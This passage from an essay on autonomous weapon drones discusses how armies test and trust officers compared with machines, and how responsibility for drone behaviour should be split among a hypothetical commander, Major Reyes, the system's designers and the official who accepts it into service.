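Armies send young officers into battle without secretly testing whether they would shell a village. Demanding much more proof from a machine can seem unfair, or at least inconsistent, especially when company commanders in Shattuck's test matched their commander's intent in only 34 per cent of their decisions.

Armies test lieutenants over years. The U.S. Army tells leaders to give closer direction until they are satisfied that a subordinate understands the task, and to allow more latitude as their confidence grows. Commanders assess people two echelons down, and put them in situations where they have to decide and live with the result. Long observation can show that even a brave officer is unfit for high command. The Army quotes Genghis Khan on an officer called Yessoutai, the bravest of men, who was unfit because he never felt hunger or fatigue and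 assumed that his soldiers didn't either.

A new drone lacks the track record by which a commander judges a lieutenant, and a software update can invalidate any record it later builds. A training course doesn't change a lieutenant that much. Lieutenants also need less close testing because they have restraints that a drone lacks, such as a conscience and a fear of prison.

The objection still has some force. If a machine does a narrow task better than soldiers do, and there is good evidence for this, then holding it back until it is perfect will cause avoidable deaths. Armies should compare it with what people would actually do at that ford at five in the morning after two nights without sleep. They might also test their officers' grasp of intent more often.

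### The people who built it

Engineers decided what counts as a tracked armoured vehicle when they chose the pictures that trained the software, and testers decided how many mistakes were acceptable. Major Reyes cannot give any of them orders and may never meet them. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* calls the operator a latecomer and argues that control has to begin with a design that lets the operator influence what the weapon does.

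Commanders have always relied on equipment made by people they don't know, such as fuses, but automated systems can also determine what to attack. In 2003, Patriot crews relied on engineers' choices about which flight patterns indicated a hostile missile, and those choices contributed to the deaths of allied airmen.

Van den Hoven's earlier work on pilots suggests how to divide the responsibility. A pilot relies on many people she will never meet, but before a flight she has to check, or have someone check for her, that the aircraft's systems will let her do what she ought to do. The designers have to make that check possible. The drones' designers would therefore have to give Major Reyes test results she can use, such as how often the software mistakes an excavator for a tank in fog, rather than a single accuracy score. Devitt would also involve commanders while engineers are still designing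 the system and can easily change it.

The commander remains answerable for using the drones and for whatever she knew or should have found out about them. She cannot reasonably answer for a fault that the makers concealed or that no sensible test would have found. The army needs somebody else to answer for that, probably the official who accepted the drones into service. The commander also needs the right not to fly the drones if nobody can tell her how they behave in fog.
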